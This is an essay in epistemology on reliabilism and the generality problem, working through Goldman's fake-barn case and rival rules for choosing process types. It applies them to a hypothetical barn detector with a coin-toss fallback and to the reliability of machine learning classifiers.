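In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) describes a man called Henry who drives through the countryside with his son and names what they see, including a barn. The barn is real, and Henry has excellent eyesight and a full view of it. Most people would say that he knows it is a barn. Goldman then adds that Henry has just entered a district full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has not seen one yet, but he would mistake any of them for a barn. Goldman expected readers to withdraw the claim that Henry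 knows.

Henry's belief is true in both versions of the story, and it is equally well justified because the facades do not affect his eyesight or his evidence. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief therefore cannot explain why he would know in one version and not in the other. Goldman's earlier theory, which required the fact to cause the belief, cannot explain the difference either, because the barn causes Henry's belief in both versions. Goldman proposed instead that Henry knows only if he can distinguish his actual situation from the relevant alternatives in which the object is not a barn. A facade could have stood on that spot in either version, but the presence of facades nearby makes that possibility relevant.

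Goldman asked whether a barn facade would still be a relevant possibility if the only ones were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood in Sweden and was now gone. On one view, Henry's circumstances determine a single correct set of alternatives. On the other, the meaning of "know" leaves the set open, and people fill it in according to psychological habit. They tend to consider alternatives that are likely or close to the actual situation, and stranger ones after a class on Descartes's evil demon. Goldman was attracted to the second view but stayed officially neutral. The set of relevant alternatives determines which cases count, much as the range of evaluation does for a reliability score, so he left that range open too.

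Goldman did narrow the set in another way. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field that wolves also visit, and believes that it is a dog. He would mistake a wolf for a dog, but it would be absurd to deny that he knows the dachshund is a dog. On Goldman's account, Oscar recognises dogs by several mental schemas, each with its own visual features. A long body and droopy ears prompted this belief, and a wolf has neither. A possible mistake therefore counts against Oscar only if the other object would look the same to him in every respect that helped cause his belief. This rule excludes the wolves, but Henry's facades still count because they look just like barns.

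### Widening the region

In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom used Goldman's barn facade case to argue against the hope that reliability could make knowledge a purely natural fact. In his version, the county has one real barn and 999 facades, but the state's 99 other counties have only real barns. The rest of the country builds facades, while real barns may be far more common in the world as a whole.

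The numbers in the table are invented. The county has ten real barns, all in one village. Henry believes "that's a barn" of every building that looks like one.

| Cases counted | Buildings that look like barns | Real barns | Henry's "barn" beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| This one look | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Village | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| County | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| State | 100,000 | 99,010 | 99% |
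| Country | 5,000,000 | 148,010 | 3% |
| World | 500,000,000 | 495,148,010 | 99% |

Henry's look at the barn belongs to every row, because it is equally true that he is looking at this barn, in this county and in this state. Brandom argues that Henry's reliability is clear once we choose a reference class, but that nothing in the world apart from our interests makes one class the correct one. A reliabilist who wants to say whether Henry knows he is seeing a barn must therefore add something that the natural facts do not supply.

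Brandom admits that few situations contain regions that alternate so neatly, but he needs only one as a counterexample to the claim that natural facts always settle who knows what.

### Reliability as permission to infer

On Brandom's own account, to call someone reliable is to endorse an inference from what they are inclined to say to its being true. He imagines an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by eye. She distrusts this ability and always runs chemical tests, but her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are usually right. When they call her reliable, they are prepared to infer "it is Toltec" from "she is inclined to call it Toltec".

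The region then becomes an extra premise. If we know that Henry reports a barn and that he is somewhere in the state, we can reasonably conclude that there is a barn, but not if we also learn that he is in the county with the facades. Both premises about his location are true, but they don't lead to a contradiction because they belong to different inferences, and new information often undermines a good inference.

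Egré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, reach a similar diagnosis using formal logic. They treat the case as a test of when someone may infer "it is a barn" from "it looks like a barn". Henry's reason happens to support a truth, but it would have supported a falsehood if he had picked one of the fakes. They therefore deny that it has to be an "adequate" reason, though it could be one in a county without fakes. They deliberately leave "adequate" unanalysed, so their logic doesn't determine how far away the fakes must be for the reason to be adequate.

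Brandom's account works well for someone deciding whether to rely on a report. A passenger who knows only which state they are in may trust Henry, while a local who has heard about the facades should not. Someone who knows both facts should judge him by the county, because that information is more specific. But the account makes Henry's reliability depend on what the person assessing him knows, so it doesn't give a single answer to whether Henry knows.

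### Weighting the fakes by distance

Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, thinks that there is such a fact. He objects that Brandom rejects every possible solution without discussing any, and proposes one based on conditional probabilities. He asks how likely Henry would be to believe in a barn if there were no barn in front of him. Places without a barn either have a facade or have nothing that looks like a barn, as in an open field. Therefore

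P(believes | no barn) = P(believes | facade) × P(facade | no barn) + P(believes | field) × P(field | no barn)

Henry almost always mistakes a facade for a barn but almost never mistakes an empty field for one, so the first factor is close to 1 and P(believes | field) is close to 0. The result is roughly P(facade | no barn), the proportion of places without a barn that have a facade. This is a false alarm rate, unlike the shares in the table. The empty fields in the 99 counties without facades lower it, but the real barns there don't affect it.

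At first this seems to bring the problem back, because facades occupy a large proportion of the barnless places in the county but a small proportion of those in the state. Zalabardo answers by counting every place and weighting each by the probability that Henry is there. For simplicity, he assumes that this probability falls with distance.

Suppose that, when Henry is not in front of a barn, there is a 70% chance that he is in the county, a 25% chance that he is elsewhere in the state and a 5% chance that he is farther away. Suppose also that facades occupy 60% of the county's barnless places and none in the rest of the state. The county then contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the false alarm rate, and places outside the state add at most 0.05. The rate is therefore between 0.42 and 0.47 whatever people build outside the state, even in other galaxies. On these figures, Henry does not know that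 he is looking at a barn.

Sherrilyn Roush had also raised the difficulty of deciding which facts to hold fixed when calculating such probabilities. A palaeontologist who knows that a certain dinosaur was a vegetarian might have become a taxi driver instead, and would then probably have had no belief about it. If we let her career vary, she is very unlikely to hold the belief even when it is true. Zalabardo avoids this difficulty by using a ratio, P(believes | true) ÷ P(believes | false). The chance of another career should lower both probabilities in the same proportion, so the ratio stays high. Henry's ratio is only between 2.1 and 2.4 on the invented figures, if he always recognises a real barn.

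The weights give a stable answer only if there is a fact about how likely Henry is to be in each place. Zalabardo holds that the laws of nature determine these probabilities, but estimating them from distance alone is a simplification. Henry will hardly ever meet the facades a mile away if he drives a bus on a route that passes only the village's ten real barns, but he is likely to meet one soon if we describe him simply as a motorist in the county. Hájek's point that rival interpretations of probability face their own reference class problems seems to apply here. Still, the proposal is better than choosing a region by its political border, because someone could investigate where Henry tends to drive.

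### Narrow detectors that work among fakes

In other versions of the case, the driver has a detector that works even among the facades. These versions are relevant to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction between local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the one at hand, and global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process.

In lectures in the 1980s, Saul Kripke supposed that the builders could not make red facades, and that Henry was looking at a red barn. He was arguing against Robert Nozick's theory, which says that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. If there had been no barn, Henry might have seen a green facade and still believed "that's a barn", but he would not have believed "that's a red barn" if there had been no red barn. The theory therefore implies that Henry knows there is a red barn but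 doesn't know there is a barn, which is hard to accept.

If the county's ten real barns are all red, Henry's "red barn" beliefs there are right 10 times out of 10, and his "barn" beliefs are right 10 times out of 1,000. Both scores come from the same region, so specifying the region does not determine the score. On Goldman's account, it matters whether the colour helped to cause the belief. If Henry ignores colour when he judges that something is a barn, a green facade counts against him. If a schema for red barns prompted the belief, a green facade is no more relevant than a wolf is to Oscar's belief about the dachshund.

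Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, discuss justified belief, which is less demanding than knowledge. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, retells their story of two women in an area where all the yellow buildings are real barns and many facades are in other colours. Athena has long experience of barns and mistakes many of the facades for barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now takes every yellow building for a barn.

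Suppose that the ten real barns in Henry's county are yellow instead of red and are its only yellow buildings, and that the rest of the state has 50,000 yellow buildings, of which 1,000 are barns. Fortuna is right 10 times out of 10 in the county but only 1,010 times out of 50,010, or 2%, in the state. Athena has the same scores as Henry, 1% in the county and 99% in the state, so she does worse than Fortuna in the county and better in the state.

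Henderson and Horgan expect readers to judge that Athena's beliefs are justified and Fortuna's are not. Those judgments suggest that local reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for justification. They conclude that a justified belief must come from a "transglobally" reliable process, one that is reliable across a wide range of possible environments. Learning from past successes and failures tends to produce such processes, and Athena has learned this way. Peter Graham replies that Fortuna's real fault is that her method works by sheer luck.

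A reader can accept the verdict on Athena and still agree with Goldman about Henry. When Athena happens to look at a real barn, her general skill may justify her belief, but the fakes nearby may keep it from being knowledge. Reliability would then have to be measured over different ranges of cases for justification and for knowledge.

### Do people deny that the driver knows?

Goldman's argument begins from the judgement that Henry doesn't know he is seeing a barn. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, tested whether the public shares this judgement. They recruited 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York City. Each person read about Gerald, who drives with his son through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings and the townspeople have put up house facades to keep tourists coming. Gerald correctly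 points out a cow and a real house.

Some participants rated whether Gerald knew that he had seen a cow, and others rated whether he knew that he had seen a house, on a scale from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). In one version Gerald had not yet seen any facades, and in the other he had already seen many. The researchers kept only the 169 people who agreed that Gerald thought he had seen the object and that he really had seen it.

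| Average rating | Cow | House |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald has met no facades | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Gerald has met many facades | 5.19 | 4.51 |
| Participants aged 30 or under | 4.93 | 4.89 |
| Participants over 30 | 5.34 | 3.64 |

Participants were less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house than about the cow, but on average they still placed him on the "knows" side of the scale. The difference came almost entirely from people over 30. Colaço and colleagues suggest that older people may be more averse to risk, or may more often have been wrong about things they seemed to know, but they accept that the cause could be something else that varies with age.

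The researchers varied only how many facades Gerald had already passed, and found no effect. They did not vary how many stood in the area, so the result does not show that people ignore the share of fakes in a region.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Colaço and colleagues report that Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) found undergraduates fairly willing to attribute knowledge in a fake-barn case, whatever other cases they had read first. Wright (2010), however, found that most people attributed knowledge after reading an unclear case, but only a minority did so after reading a clear one. In Wright's story every barn except one is fake, and Colaço and colleagues speculate that this made the role of luck more obvious.

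Philosophers also disagree about the barn facade cases. According to Colaço and colleagues, Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne argued in 2005 that even Goldman's original story never produced a stable judgment that the person lacks knowledge. Egré and colleagues also describe philosophers' intuitions as less stable about these cases than about Gettier's original ones.

If Goldman's second view is right and people supply different sets of alternatives, we should expect their judgements to vary somewhat. The experiments don't establish that explanation, but they do mean that the judgement that Henry doesn't know is, by itself, weak evidence for measuring reliability over the county. They weaken Brandom's argument less, because Henry's score changes with the region whether or not anyone denies that he knows.

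### A robot arm that tracks instead of predicting

In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) apply the barn case to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from the results of its actions. Some researchers in that field want to express everything a machine knows as predictions about its future sensations. Kearney and Pilarski ask whether accuracy is enough to make such a prediction knowledge. A program that outputs random values can be exactly right at one moment by chance, so an evaluator has to check more than one moment. But an evaluator can't feasibly test every possible state, and Kearney and Pilarski agree with Brandom that nothing in the world makes one set of states the right one to test.

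They illustrate the problem with data from a robotic arm that a person had steered through a manipulation task. Two learned predictors had to estimate the future angle of the elbow motor. The target was a weighted sum of the coming angles,

c₁ + 0.99c₂ + 0.99²c₃ + …

where c₁ is the angle at the next time step and later angles count for gradually less. This amounts to looking about 2.5 seconds ahead. The predictors used the same learning method and differed only in how they represented the state of the arm.

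One predictor's output rose and fell before the angle did, while the other's only followed the angle as it changed. Kearney and Pilarski compared both outputs with the values that actually followed, and the predictor that only tracked the angle had the smaller error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. By accuracy alone it was the better candidate for knowledge, although it did not anticipate anything.

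This goes beyond Brandom's problem, in which Henry's score depends on the region. The tracker was ahead over the whole trial as well as from moment to moment, so choosing different moments would not obviously reverse the ranking. Part of the difficulty is what the error measures. Engineers use predictions like these to help control bionic limbs, and a signal that changes only when the arm does gives no advance warning of a movement.

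## Is the branch that answered a process of its own?

Design B's log shows which branch produced each answer, but not whether we should judge a "barn" from the detector by the detector's record (98% correct) or the whole system's (54.8% correct). Philosophers have proposed several general rules for choosing the process type, and they give conflicting answers in this case. Some of the rules draw on an older idea that we should judge a belief by the path that actually led to it rather than by paths that might have.

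### The grandmother's fallback

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick describes a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill or dead, the family would have told her he was well to spare her distress. Her belief has something like a detector and a fallback behind it. She relies on her eyes when he is there, and otherwise on relatives who would reassure her whatever the truth.

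The case threatened Nozick's sensitivity condition, which Kripke attacked with his red barn example. The condition requires that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false. The grandmother would have believed that her grandson was well even if he had been ill, because her relatives would have told her so, yet she plainly knows that he is well when he is standing in front of her. Nozick therefore tied the condition to the method the person actually used. It now requires that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false and they had used the same method to check it. If the grandmother had looked at her grandson when he was ill, she would have seen that he was ill, so she meets the condition regardless of what her relatives would have said.

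Design B shows how much this change can matter, if we treat shares of photographs as a rough guide to what would have happened. The whole system answers "barn" for 4,295 of the 8,570 photographs without a barn (about 50%), so a correct "barn" fails the condition if the method is the whole system. The detector fires on only 20 of those photographs (0.2%), so the same answer comes close to passing if the method is the detector. "Using the detector" has to mean running it on the photograph. If it meant that the detector had fired, the answer would be "barn" in every case we considered, and no output could pass.

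However, Nozick counted two methods as one if they are the same in the believer's experience, so a person in a tank whose experiences come from electrodes uses the same method as a person who really sees. The grandmother has two methods, because looking at a boy and hearing news of him are different experiences. A user of design B sees the word "barn" on a screen whichever branch produced it, so that user has only one method, reading the software's answer, and it fails the condition. If a label named the branch, the user would have two methods, and the detector's answers could then pass the condition.

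### Typing by evidence

Juan Comesaña's 2006 rule also depends on the evidence the believer has. Under this rule, the relevant type is believing a particular claim on the basis of particular evidence. For a user of design B, the evidence is that the software answered "barn", so the score is the 21.9% for all of the system's "barn" answers, not the detector's 98% or the overall 54.8%. A label naming the branch would change the user's evidence and therefore the score.

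This matches the advice a sensible user would want, but it brings back the notion of evidence, which Goldman had hoped to do without. Comesaña argues that reliabilists may use that notion. Even if he is right, they still have to say how finely to describe the evidence, for example as the word "barn" or as the word "barn" beside photograph 4,117.

*Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* argues that the rule fails to solve the problem and leads reliabilism to new bad verdicts. A lucky guess that 17 times 23 is 391 illustrates how that can happen, since that belief has a perfect record on any evidence, even a horoscope.

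### Typing by everyday description

Martin Jönsson (2013) ran the kind of experiments Olsson had called for. In two of them, people described in their own words how someone had come to believe something, and tended to converge on plain descriptions such as "seeing" and "hearing". In a third, people's ratings of the reliability of these processes correlated closely with other ratings of how justified the resulting beliefs were.

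Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, describes two possible results that would have counted against reliabilism. The first is that people agree that a belief is justified but also agree that its source is unreliable. The second is that they agree about justification but disagree about reliability, which is what Olsson takes Conee and Feldman to predict. Jönsson's correlation is evidence against both.

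Jönsson bases his rule on these findings. Under this rule, whether a belief is justified depends on who is judging it, because the relevant type is the one under which that person thinks of the process, and its reliability is whatever that person estimates. Most onlookers would say of a design B user that "the computer told her", which attributes the answer to the whole system. Their estimates of its reliability may be far from 54.8%. A customer who has read only that the detector is 98% accurate may judge the belief justified, while an engineer who has seen the full results judges it unjustified. If both learned that the software had tossed a coin, they would probably say that it guessed, so everyday language can distinguish the branches once people know about them.

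Under Olsson's own rule, we start with the most specific everyday category that fits the event, judge whether it is reliable, and then pick the broadest category with the same verdict. Suppose that the threshold is 90% and that people recognise only two categories, the detector's answers and the program's answers. Although the detector is identical in both designs, we pick the detector in design B, because the program as a whole is unreliable, and the whole program in design A, because it also passes, at 95.3%.

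Lyons (2019), in *Algorithm and Parameters*, objects that Olsson sets no lower limit on how specific a category can be, so the single case problem returns. Lyons also thinks that Jönsson and Olsson are answering a different question from his, because they explain why people call beliefs justified and he wants to know which beliefs are justified.

### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons takes his types from cognitive psychology. An algorithm, in his sense, is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. Looking up the answer in a table, adding repeatedly, and using the column method taught in schools are three different algorithms for multiplying two numbers. A parameter is a psychological variable that affects processing in a lawlike way, such as attention, the contrast of an image, or how closely an object matches a stored template. Two events belong to the same type when their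 complete algorithms match and every parameter has the same value.

In the case of Smith and her maple, this rule excludes "identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction" as a relevant type, because the window pane is not a psychological variable. If the glass were frosted, it would matter only through its effect on the image her visual system received.

The rule is harder to apply to a program with branches, and we can read it in two ways. On one reading, the detector and the coin toss are separate processes. Psychologists similarly treat finding a printed word in memory and converting its letters into sounds as two routes to reading aloud, even though both lead from print to speech. Under Lyons's test for separate algorithms, a person's abilities to recognise dogs and to recognise cats share an algorithm if no injury could destroy the first without also destroying the second. An engineer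 can delete design B's coin toss and the detector will still find barns, so the detector counts as a separate process and its answers score 98%.

On the other reading, "if the detector fires, answer 'barn'; otherwise toss a coin" is itself a step-by-step procedure, and every photograph goes through it. The photographs differ in content, but Lyons insists that a difference in content alone does not make a different process. All 10,000 answers then belong to one type, whose reliability is 54.8%.

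The first reading fits his theory better, because he types a belief by the processes that helped to cause it, and when the detector fires, no coin toss helps to cause the answer. But the branches are not quite symmetrical, because the system tosses the coin only after the detector has run without firing. A fallback answer therefore comes from a process that includes both components.

The damage test has a problem with software that it may not have with brains. The opening-hours service keeps a list of 200 shops, and an engineer can delete any entry without affecting the other 199. Taken literally, the test would split the list into 200 processes, each giving a single answer and each perfectly reliable if its entry was correct and useless if it was not. Lyons describes looking up an answer in a table as one algorithm, so he presumably wouldn't accept this result, but a programmer using his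 test would need a further rule to avoid it.

Parameters can also divide a branch into types. Lyons counts the degree of match to a template as a parameter, and many detectors compute something like it. Suppose that 900 of the barn detector's firings were strong matches and 897 of those were right, while the other 100 were weak matches and 83 of those were right. The detector's 98% would then be an average over two types, one right 99.7% of the time and the other 83%.

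### The machine's steps and the user's

The discussion so far applies Lyons's rule to the software, but reliabilism is about beliefs, and the belief here is the user's. Lyons does not insist that all psychological processes are internal to the person, though he assumes it when he develops the theory in detail. On that assumption, the process consists of reading the word on the screen, understanding it and accepting it, whichever hidden branch answered. The user may also accept answers from many programs other than design B in the same way. If so, the relevant type would be broader than the whole system, and neither 98% nor 54.8% would measure its reliability.

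Lyons gives the example of an uncle who comes to believe something he heard on Fox News. The channel is neither part of the algorithm nor a parameter. But if the uncle's special affinity with the channel makes him readier to believe what he hears, that affinity is a parameter. By the same reasoning, the label "from the detector" affects the type of belief a user forms only if it changes how the user processes the answer.

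Lyons mentions the possibility that a process spans more than one person, in which case the speaker's thinking would be part of the process behind the listener's belief. If a process can also extend into a machine, the software's steps are part of it too, and we again have to decide how to read a branching program. Under his rule, a hidden branch can affect a user's justification only if the process extends into the machine.

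### Adding instead of multiplying

Someone who thinks that multiplying two numbers means adding them will say, correctly, that 2 times 2 is 4. Among positive whole numbers this is the method's only success. If m + n = mn, then

(m − 1)(n − 1) = 1

and both factors on the left must be 1, so m and n are both 2. Over the 100 pairs of numbers from 1 to 10, the method is right once. Lyons uses the example to show why reliability should belong to the whole procedure. The belief that 2 times 2 is 4 comes from the same steps as the belief that 3 times 5 is 8, and he holds that it is just as unjustified.

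Conversely, when the barn detector mistakes a large shed for a barn, its wrong answer belongs to the same 98% type as its right ones, provided that the parameters match. Lyons accepts this consequence even for logic. He imagines people who judge an argument valid if they can't think of a counterexample within a few tenths of a second. If they are good at finding counterexamples, the method is reliable, and when they miss one, their belief in a conclusion that doesn't follow is as justified as their belief in one that does.

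We can turn the adding method into a detector with a fallback by writing a second program that answers 4 from memory if both numbers are 2 and otherwise adds them. The two programs give the same answer for every pair, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. But if branches count as processes, the second program's answer for 2 and 2 comes from a perfectly reliable process, while the plain program's answer comes from one that is right 1% of the time. This distinction makes some sense, since a child who has memorised one product and adds for all the others does seem to know that product.

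The worry is that a programmer could check the answers first and then write a separate branch for each one that happens to be right. Every correct answer would then have its own flawless process. A reliabilist could object that this is a bad way to build branches, but Lyons leaves aside whether a process must itself have a reliable origin.

### Splitting until the score stops changing

James Beebe's rule of 2004 seems at first to give the branch exactly the credit it deserves. He begins by requiring that all members of the relevant type solve the same information-processing problem, by the same algorithm, in systems with the same basic cognitive abilities. Many types meet these conditions, including pointless ones such as "seeing on a Wednesday", so he adds a statistical test. A feature F is statistically relevant to a type T when

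P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T)

A type is homogeneous when no feature divides it in this way, and the relevant type is the broadest homogeneous one that contains the event. Seeing is not homogeneous, because people see more accurately from close up, and seeing from close up is not homogeneous either, because accuracy also depends on the light. Once distance, light and anything else that affects accuracy are fixed, adding "on a Wednesday" should not change the accuracy, so the relevant type does not include the day.

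If we start with all of design B's answers as one type, the detector's firing is a relevant feature because it raises the score from 54.8% to 98%, so the rule splits the answers by branch. But the detector's answers are not homogeneous, since it is right about all 980 barns it flags and wrong about all 20 sheds. The coin's answers also divide further, first into "barn" guesses at 5% and "no barn" guesses at 95%, and then into right and wrong ones. The splitting ends with 5,480 correct answers at 100% and 4,520 incorrect ones at 0%. Because the rule selects the broadest homogeneous type, it puts the detector's finds in the same class as the coin's lucky guesses and no longer distinguishes the branches.

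Dutant and Olsson (2013) proved in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that this always happens. Suppose that an event produced a true belief and that Beebe's rule assigns it the type T. Let T⁺ be all the members of T that produced true beliefs, so the reliability of T⁺ is 1. If the reliability of T were less than 1, belonging to T⁺ would be a statistically relevant feature, and T would not be homogeneous. But the rule selects only homogeneous types, so the reliability of T must be 1. By the same argument, if the event produced a false belief, the reliability of its type must be 0. So whenever the rule selects a type, the belief is reliable if it is true and unreliable if it is false.

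The adding method is a small example of the collapse. Its score rises from 1% over the numbers from 1 to 10, to 11% over the numbers from 1 to 3, to 100% when both numbers are 2. Beebe's rule allows the narrowing to continue to this last step, so it rates the belief that 2 times 2 is 4 as perfectly reliable. Lyons's rule stops it earlier, because the truth of an answer has no effect on the steps that lead to it and so can't be a parameter.

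Dutant and Olsson also show that the rule may not pick a unique type. Suppose the detector examines four photographs, one for each combination of day or night and near or far, and gets only the distant night photograph wrong. It is then right about both daytime photographs and both nearby ones. If only these two features and their combinations can define a type, the nearby daytime photograph belongs to two broadest homogeneous types, daytime photographs and nearby photographs, and neither contains the other. This flaw seems less serious than the collapse, because a homogeneous type has the same reliability as each of its subtypes. Two such types that share a subtype must therefore be equally reliable, so it makes no difference which one we use.

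### Attempts to stop the splitting

Dutant and Olsson tried several repairs themselves. One is to ignore features that don't move the score across the threshold for reliability. With a threshold of 90%, the detector's strong and weak matches would still fall on different sides, and even without that division its 20 errors would form a subtype far below the threshold. Another is to ignore any feature that changes the score by less than a set amount. This fails for any amount below 50 percentage points, because when a type contains both true and false beliefs, either the true ones or the false ones score at least 50 points away from the type's average.

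A better repair restores a restriction that Beebe left out when he adapted his test from Wesley Salmon's solution to the reference class problem for probability, which is the insurer's problem. Salmon did not allow a class that we can pick out only by referring to the outcome. When we want the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn, for example, he allowed the class "every draw after a red ball" but not "every draw of a red ball". The restriction blocks the proof because T⁺ is defined in terms of the truth of the beliefs, which is the outcome here.

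However, many permitted features predict the truth almost as well. Dutant and Olsson imagine that Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. Her method is poor, but it does well near maples, and that condition can be described as "in the vicinity of maple trees" or "near DNA of a certain chemical kind" without mentioning whether her belief is true. The mapping company would have the same problem if the county's tax records listed every barn. Among photographs of places on the list, all of design B's coin-tossed "barn" answers would be right, so the rule would rate those guesses as perfectly reliable. That rating would address the insurer's question of how likely the answer is to be true, instead of the reliabilist's question.

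Restricting the features to natural kinds, the categories that appear in scientific laws, would exclude tax records. But psychology, neuroscience and chemistry classify the same event differently, and Dutant and Olsson see no clear reason to prefer one science's categories over another's.

Kampa (2018), in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, proposes a different limit, under which a subtype counts only if it involves a narrower problem, procedure or kind of system than the larger type. If a type has five members, three true and two false, and they all solve the same problem in the same way, Kampa's rule keeps them together at 60%. Beebe's rule would separate them into 100% and 0%.

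For design B, this could give the result expected from Beebe's rule. The detector's route is a narrower procedure than the whole program, so the rule can divide the system by branch. Barns and sheds go through the same detector, so the division can stop there, with a reliability of 98%. As with Lyons's rule, this depends on treating a branch as a procedure in its own right.

However, Kampa's answer to one objection makes it harder to stop dividing the process at the branch. The objection is that good light and other outside conditions affect reliability, but his limit seems to exclude them because they are not part of the believer's procedure. He replies that a system's inputs help define the problem it is solving, and that those inputs depend on the surroundings. But photographs of barns and photographs of sheds are also different inputs. If they pose different problems, the detector's answers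 split again into groups that are 100% and 0% reliable, so the rule needs a limit on how finely inputs can divide a problem. Tolly's *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* (2019) argues against Kampa's repair as a whole.

### Which rules credit the branch

Under rules based on the believer's experience, evidence or everyday descriptions, the detector counts as a process of its own only when someone can tell that it answered. If nobody can tell, it counts only under a rule based on the software's own steps. The table applies each rule to a correct answer of "barn" from design B's detector.

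| Rule | Branch hidden | Branch labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Whole system | Detector |
| Comesaña | The system's "barn" answers (21.9%) | The detector's "barn" answers (98%) |
| Jönsson | Whole system, as the judge rates it | Probably the detector, as the judge rates it |
| Lyons, user's thinking only | How the user reads and accepts such messages | The same, unless the label changes the user's processing |
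| Lyons, software included | Detector (98%), or whole system (54.8%) if the program is one algorithm | The same |
| Beebe | No type, or all correct answers (100%) | The same |
| Kampa | Detector (98%), if inputs do not divide it further | The same |

Lyons's rule with the software included seems the most useful for a company deciding whether to keep the detector, because it separates components that the company can repair or remove. Comesaña's 21.9% is more useful to a user who can't see the branches.

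A company that credits the detector still has to choose which photographs to test it on, because the same steps give a lower score where barns are scarce. Lyons deliberately leaves open how to choose the environment, which he treats as a separate problem from choosing the process. He asks whether a process counts as reliable if it works beside some rocks but not a few feet away.

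## Should reliability be measured only over cases like the one at hand?

Lyons leaves the choice of environment open, and Buijsman takes it up. He argues that reliabilists should judge a belief by how its process performs on similar cases, instead of counting everything the process might ever do. His main example is a person who believes whatever an AI system outputs, having heard only that it did well in tests. The argument has six steps:

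1. Such a person can form justified beliefs.
2. On a reliabilist view, the process behind those beliefs must then be reliable.
3. Over all possible inputs, almost every machine learning system is unreliable.
4. So either the relevant process type is narrower than "believing this system", or only some tokens of that type count.
5. No acceptable rule for choosing types gives a narrower one.
6. Therefore only some of the tokens count.

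A critic could deny steps 1, 3 or 5.

### Performance over all inputs

Part of the case for step 3 rests on meaningless inputs. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible grey pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, and nearly all of them look like static. A classifier that has to pick a label from a fixed list will call each of them a dog, a bus or something else on the list. This point is weaker against current chatbots, which can reply that a picture shows only noise.

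Realistic pictures also caused errors. Buijsman cites a 2019 experiment in which Alcorn and colleagues showed an image recognition model vehicles in different poses. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter in their usual positions with 100% confidence, but it classified a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned bus as a snowplough. Overall, it misclassified 97% of possible poses. That figure gives every pose equal weight, although some poses, such as an overturned bus, are rare on real roads.

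His other main example is software that classified faces as male or female, which Buolamwini and Gebru tested in 2018. Accuracy was about 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the worst-served group. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

Both results are now out of date. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the face test in 2019 and found that the companies had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. But vision remains a weak point. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

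A system can also become unreliable when the world changes. Before the covid-19 pandemic, a sudden purchase of garden equipment was a good reason for a fraud detector to flag a transaction. During the pandemic, many honest customers made such purchases. The range of cases used to measure reliability must therefore be limited by date as well as place, although Buijsman does not try to say which dates.

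In support of step 1, he points out that a simple model can predict house prices better than people can, as long as the houses resemble those it learned from. It would be strange if nobody could gain a justified belief from its predictions. A critic might object that users often can't tell when a house is too different from those the model learned from. In experiments he cites, people relied on such a model more for unfamiliar kinds of houses, where it did worse. But reliabilism has never required believers to know that their process is reliable, so this objection persuades only someone who already rejects reliabilism.

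Step 5 is the weakest step when applied to a detector with a fallback. The neural networks in his examples take every input through the same steps, so an evaluator who sorts processes by their steps can't divide them any further. Design B has separate steps for its detector and its coin toss, so on one reading of Lyons's rule the detector is a narrower type. The evaluator would still need to choose the range of cases over which to measure that type's reliability.

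### Similar contents and similar inputs

Buijsman limits the range of cases in two ways, the first of which is by the content of the belief. If a system reports a hammer, we want to know how well it handles hammers, and its record with printers matters little. Wong and colleagues found that image recognition models were good at teapots, cats and hammers but bad at screens and printers. The range should include cases where the system gives a similar answer and cases where a similar answer would have been correct, so that misses count as well as false alarms.

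In the mapping company's 10,000 photographs, design A answers "barn" 1,000 times and misses another 450 barns, so it is right in 980 of 1,450 cases, or 68%. Design B answers "barn" 5,500 times and misses 225 barns, so it is right in 1,205 of 5,725 cases, or 21%. Forecasters call this share the critical success index, which Gilbert proposed in 1884 during the dispute over Finley's tornado forecasts. The index leaves out correct "no barn" answers, so a program that never answers "barn" scores 0%.

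Counting the misses makes sense if we are asking whether a system can recognise barns, but it seems too harsh on a user of design A who has just read the answer "barn". That answer is right 98% of the time, yet with a threshold of 90%, the content limit alone would make the user's belief unjustified.

The second limit could rescue the belief, because it keeps only cases whose inputs are close to the actual input. If a classifier has labelled a white man's face, the range consists mainly of similar faces, on which the 2018 software was very accurate. If it has labelled a Black woman's face, the range contains faces on which the software did much worse. Buijsman also wants the changes to be plausible, so the range includes a face with a slightly different nose but not one with a third eye.

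As an example of a way to measure closeness, he cites a formula that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used in 2017:

distance(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

Here x and x′ are two inputs, and k runs over their features, such as the age and income on a loan application. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of people's values from the median value. Dividing each difference by MADₖ keeps features with large numbers from dominating the total. Suppose the deviation is 8 years for age and £10,000 for income. Two applicants who differ by 4 years and £5,000 are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit apart, while two of the same age whose incomes differ by £30,000 are 3 units apart.

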